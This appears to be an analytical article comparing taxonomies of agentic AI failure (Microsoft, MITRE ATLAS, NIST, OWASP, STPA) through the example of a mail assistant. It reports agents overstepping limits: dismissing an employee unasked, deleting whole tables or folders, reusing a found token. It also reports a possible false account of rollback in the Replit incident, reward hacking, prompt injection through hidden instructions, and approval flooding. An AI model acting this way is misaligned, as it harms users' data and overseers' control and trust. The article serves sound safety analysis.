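*Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues) sorts failures by the kind of harm. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which tests AI systems by trying to make them fail, published it in April 2025. A security failure damages the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the agent system. A safety failure typically harms users or society, for example when a biased system gives one group worse service. The taxonomy lists 16 security failures and 11 safety failures, and separates those unique to agents from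 those that also occur in other AI systems.

This scheme classifies excessive agency as a security failure, even though its example of one has no attacker. In that example, a manager asks an agent for advice about an underperforming employee. The agent has access to every function of the personnel system, decides that dismissal is the best solution, and processes it without consulting the manager. Of the ten existing security failures, only this one and loss of data provenance have examples in which nobody is hostile.

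Very similar accidents appear under safety:

- Misinterpretation of instructions: a user discussing a database record tells an agent to "get rid of it", and the agent deletes the whole table.
- Prioritisation that leads to safety problems: an agent has to add entries to a database that is nearly full, so it deletes all the existing entries to make room.

An investigator could therefore classify the lost folder as excessive agency, based on the assistant's access, or as misinterpretation, based on the request. Tighter permissions or a confirmation step could help in either case. A security team that read only the security column would find the case of the dismissed employee but miss the case of the deleted table.

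The wrong deadline belongs under hallucinations, which Bryan and colleagues class as a safety failure. They have no separate entry for overreliance, but they describe organisational knowledge loss as a subset of it. In their example, a company leaves its bookkeeping to an agent, the provider goes out of business, and nobody at the company remembers how to produce the accounts. This is a loss of skill over time, unlike the user's misplaced trust in one summary.

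The scheme also divides failures of human approval between security and safety. Bypass of human approval is a security failure, as when an attacker floods a user with requests until the user approves a malicious one. If a legitimate request omits an email's recipient or contents, the failure is insufficient information for meaningful consent, which comes under safety. Fatigue from a long series of clear, harmless requests doesn't quite fit either entry.

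According to Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), the second version of the taxonomy added seven categories, all of them attacks or aids to attack. They include malicious plugins and images with hidden instructions. An agent might reveal the names of its tools in answer to an innocent question, but Microsoft includes this because it helps attackers. The new version drew on a year of red-team exercises, which may explain the emphasis on attacks.

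### Catalogues that cover only attacks

MITRE's ATLAS, the Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems, catalogues the methods that attackers use against AI. It grew out of work in 2020 to codify the security failures of AI systems, according to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025). ATLAS does not cover the lost folder or the wrong deadline because neither involved an attacker.

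*Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), has the same limit. It acknowledges that design flaws can cause failures "outside the context of adversarial use, such as inaccuracy", but explicitly excludes them. It classifies attacks by factors such as the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. Even its term "misaligned outputs" refers to attackers using prompt injection to make a model untrustworthy, not to accidents.

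Agents appear in this taxonomy as targets that an attacker might hijack. The assistant's deletion of the client folder would be in scope if a hidden instruction in one of the newsletters had caused it, but not if it followed a misunderstanding.

A narrow scope is reasonable for people who study attacks, and some of their advice is useful against accidents too. Vassilev and colleagues suggest that designers assume a model with access to sensitive data may leak it, and a model able to take undesirable actions may take them. But a company that used only an attack catalogue to classify its incidents would have nowhere to record either accident.

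### How has NIST's approach changed?

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a voluntary guide to generative AI, describes a broader set of 12 risks. One is confabulation, NIST's name for hallucination. Another is human-AI configuration, which covers ways that people and AI systems interact badly, including automation bias and over-reliance.

In the wrong-deadline example, the false date falls under NIST's confabulation category, and the user's failure to check it falls under human-AI configuration. OWASP has shifted its emphasis between these two problems as it renamed and redefined a single entry. NIST's separate categories make it possible to record that a model became more accurate while its users became less careful.

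NIST weakens this advantage in a footnote, where it suggests that organisations could group confabulation with technical malfunctions and human-AI configuration with "misuse by humans (or malicious use)". The second group also includes help with making weapons, and the case of a passenger who reasonably believed an airline's chatbot would fit poorly there. NIST presents the grouping as only one possibility and says that some risks cross the boundaries between groups.

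None of the 12 definitions clearly covers the lost folder. The information security definition concerns AI that makes hacking easier or gives attackers more to target. Confabulation would apply if the assistant had first told the user that the folder contained only newsletters, but deleting it without saying anything involves no false statement.

In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation issued its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*. The request covers adversarial attacks and deliberately planted backdoors. It also covers the risk that "uncompromised models" may threaten confidentiality, availability or integrity, for example through specification gaming, also called reward hacking. NIST wrote in its accompanying notice that models may harm security "even in the absence of adversarial inputs".

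Under this wording, the lost folder can be a security matter because the user has lost access to the messages. The general description is broad enough to include a misread request, although that isn't specification gaming. The wrong deadline is outside the scope because NIST wanted information about agents that change something outside themselves and excluded chatbots that do not act autonomously.

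The request was a consultation, so it did not replace the earlier list of risks. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that basic cybersecurity principles remain relevant to agents but need adapting.

### When does a model become an actor?

OWASP's LLM list treats a model as a component of an application, and its agentic list treats it as an actor that has tools and memory and can affect other systems. The mail assistant's model is a component if ordinary code always fetches the morning's messages, passes them to the model and displays the summary. It is an actor if it decides which messages to open, what to do with them and when to stop.

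Some designs fall between a component and an agent. Suppose a model only labels each message "keep" or "delete", and ordinary code deletes the messages labeled "delete". The model looks like a component because it has no memory and chooses no tools, but one wrong label can destroy a message just as an agent's deletion call could. An investigator who chose one list before looking at the failure might miss relevant advice in the other.

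OWASP (2025) published the agentic list in December of that year. Five of its ten entries are the most likely places for accidents, although their names mostly suggest an attacker:

- Tool misuse: in Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here*, agents use legitimate tools in "unsafe or unintended ways". This needs no attacker, and the lost folder fits it well.
- Identity and privilege abuse: TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes agents that "unintentionally reuse, escalate, or leak" access they have inherited. The PocketOS deletion, in which a coding agent used a token it had found, could fit here.
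- Cascading failures: an error in one agent spreads to others. One example in Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications* is a hallucinating planner that gives destructive tasks to several agents.
- Human-agent trust exploitation: a person trusts an agent too much. Most accounts add somebody or something that takes advantage of this trust.
- Rogue agents: TechRepublic describes agents that are "compromised or misaligned". A compromised agent implies an attacker, but a misaligned one does not.

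The entry on rogue agents, unlike excessive agency, requires a judgement about the cause of a failure. OWASP gives the "Replit meltdown" as its example and associates the entry with misalignment, concealment and self-directed action. But the cause of the deletion in that incident is unknown, and the agent's false statement about rollback might have been an ordinary error rather than concealment. Excessive agency would be a safer classification because limits on the agent were clearly missing, whatever caused the deletion.

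### Has overreliance become manipulation?

OWASP's agentic list mostly treats over-trust as something an attacker exploits. TechRepublic describes the list's entry on human-agent trust exploitation as over-trust that is "leveraged to manipulate users or extract sensitive data". Aikido says attackers or misaligned agents exploit this trust. In Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide*, attackers exploit it through deception, emotional manipulation or fake explanations.

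These accounts treat overreliance as the condition that makes manipulation possible, not as a failure in itself. The wrong deadline therefore doesn't qualify, because nobody tried to influence the user. Aikido and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, so they have a reason to emphasise attackers, but TechRepublic, a news site, describes the entry in much the same way.

When OWASP launched the list, it used wording that covers accidents more easily, referring to "confident, polished explanations" that misled people into approving harmful actions. An honest but mistaken explanation could do that. But this wording still concerns approving an action, so a case where someone simply believes a wrong summary would fit better under misinformation in the LLM list.

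The agentic list and Microsoft's taxonomy are not fully independent. Microsoft reports that Pete Bryan and Daniel Jones of its AI Red Team, who both worked on the taxonomy, also served on OWASP's expert review board. Agreement between the two schemes may partly reflect the same people's views.

### Starting from the losses

Engineers of safety-critical systems such as aircraft often begin with the harm they want to prevent. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed one such method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It is based on the idea that accidents can happen even when every component works as intended. The extension in the lost-folder case may have worked perfectly, because it deleted exactly what the model's call specified.

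Bryan and colleagues used a different engineering method, failure mode and effects analysis, in which analysts list the ways a system can fail and then work out the consequences. STPA works in the other direction. For the mail assistant, it has four steps:

1. Name the losses and the dangerous conditions that could lead to them. The losses might be mail that the user needs, the privacy of that mail and an important deadline. One dangerous condition is that the assistant can delete mail beyond recovery without the user's agreement. Another is that the user has a false picture of what is in the inbox.
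2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands and what information comes back. The user instructs the assistant, the model outputs calls, and the extension sends commands to the mail service. The user learns about the inbox mainly through the model's summaries.
3. Examine each command for ways it could be unsafe. A command may be missing, or harmful when given. It may come at the wrong time, or it may stop too soon or continue too long.
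4. Work out why each unsafe command might occur, and design limits that prevent it or reduce the damage.

The table applies the third step to two of the commands.

| Command | Missing | Harmful when given | Wrong time | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's call to delete | A message containing a password stays in the inbox after the user asked to remove it | The call includes client mail as well as newsletters | Deletion starts before the user has confirmed the list | Deletion continues after the user has said stop |
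| The user's approval | An urgent reply goes out late | The user approves a list that includes client mail | The user approves the list before it is final | One approval stays valid for all later deletions |

An attacker need not appear until the fourth step, as one of several possible causes. The model might include client mail in its call because the request was vague, because the software had dropped an earlier instruction, or because a malicious email contained an instruction to do so. A mail service that kept deleted messages for 30 days would reduce the damage in all these cases. The extension could also block the deletion of anything outside the list the user had confirmed.

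STPA treats the wrong deadline as an information problem. The user sees only the summary, so the analysts would ask how the user could discover the error. They might require the assistant to quote the sentence containing the deadline from the original email. This makes the designers responsible for giving users a realistic way to check.

The method takes much more work than reading a ten-item list. Suppose the mail assistant involves six commands, each of which can be unsafe in four ways. The analysts then have 24 combinations to consider. If half of those could cause harm, and each harmful one has five plausible causes, they have 60 scenarios to examine. A general-purpose agent with 100 commands would have 400 combinations before anyone had looked for causes.

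The analysts also need detailed knowledge of the system, and they have to revise their work when the developer adds an extension. They can still miss a loss or a cause. STPA doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is, so the team needs another way to decide what to fix first. Because the results apply to one design, they are less useful to a buyer comparing several suppliers.

A small team can read OWASP's list in an afternoon and remove an unnecessary function the same day. The list is probably the better place to start for most applications. The full analysis makes more sense for an agent whose mistakes could be very expensive or impossible to reverse, and the team can then use OWASP's entries to find causes to consider in the fourth step.

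The table shows where each accident would go, assuming that no attacker caused it.

| Scheme | The lost folder | The wrong deadline |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's LLM list, 2026 | Excessive agency | Misinformation |
| Siva Kumar and colleagues | Side effects, or possibly incomplete testing | No category for the user's trust |
| Bryan and colleagues | Excessive agency (security) or misinterpretation of instructions (safety) | Hallucinations (safety) |
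| MITRE ATLAS | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| Vassilev and colleagues | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| NIST, 2024 list of risks | No clear category | Confabulation and human-AI configuration |
| NIST, 2026 request on agents | Harmful behaviour by an uncompromised model | Out of scope |
| OWASP's agentic list, 2025 | Tool misuse | No clear category, unless the error spreads to other agents |
| STPA | An unsafe command to delete | A decision based on poor information |
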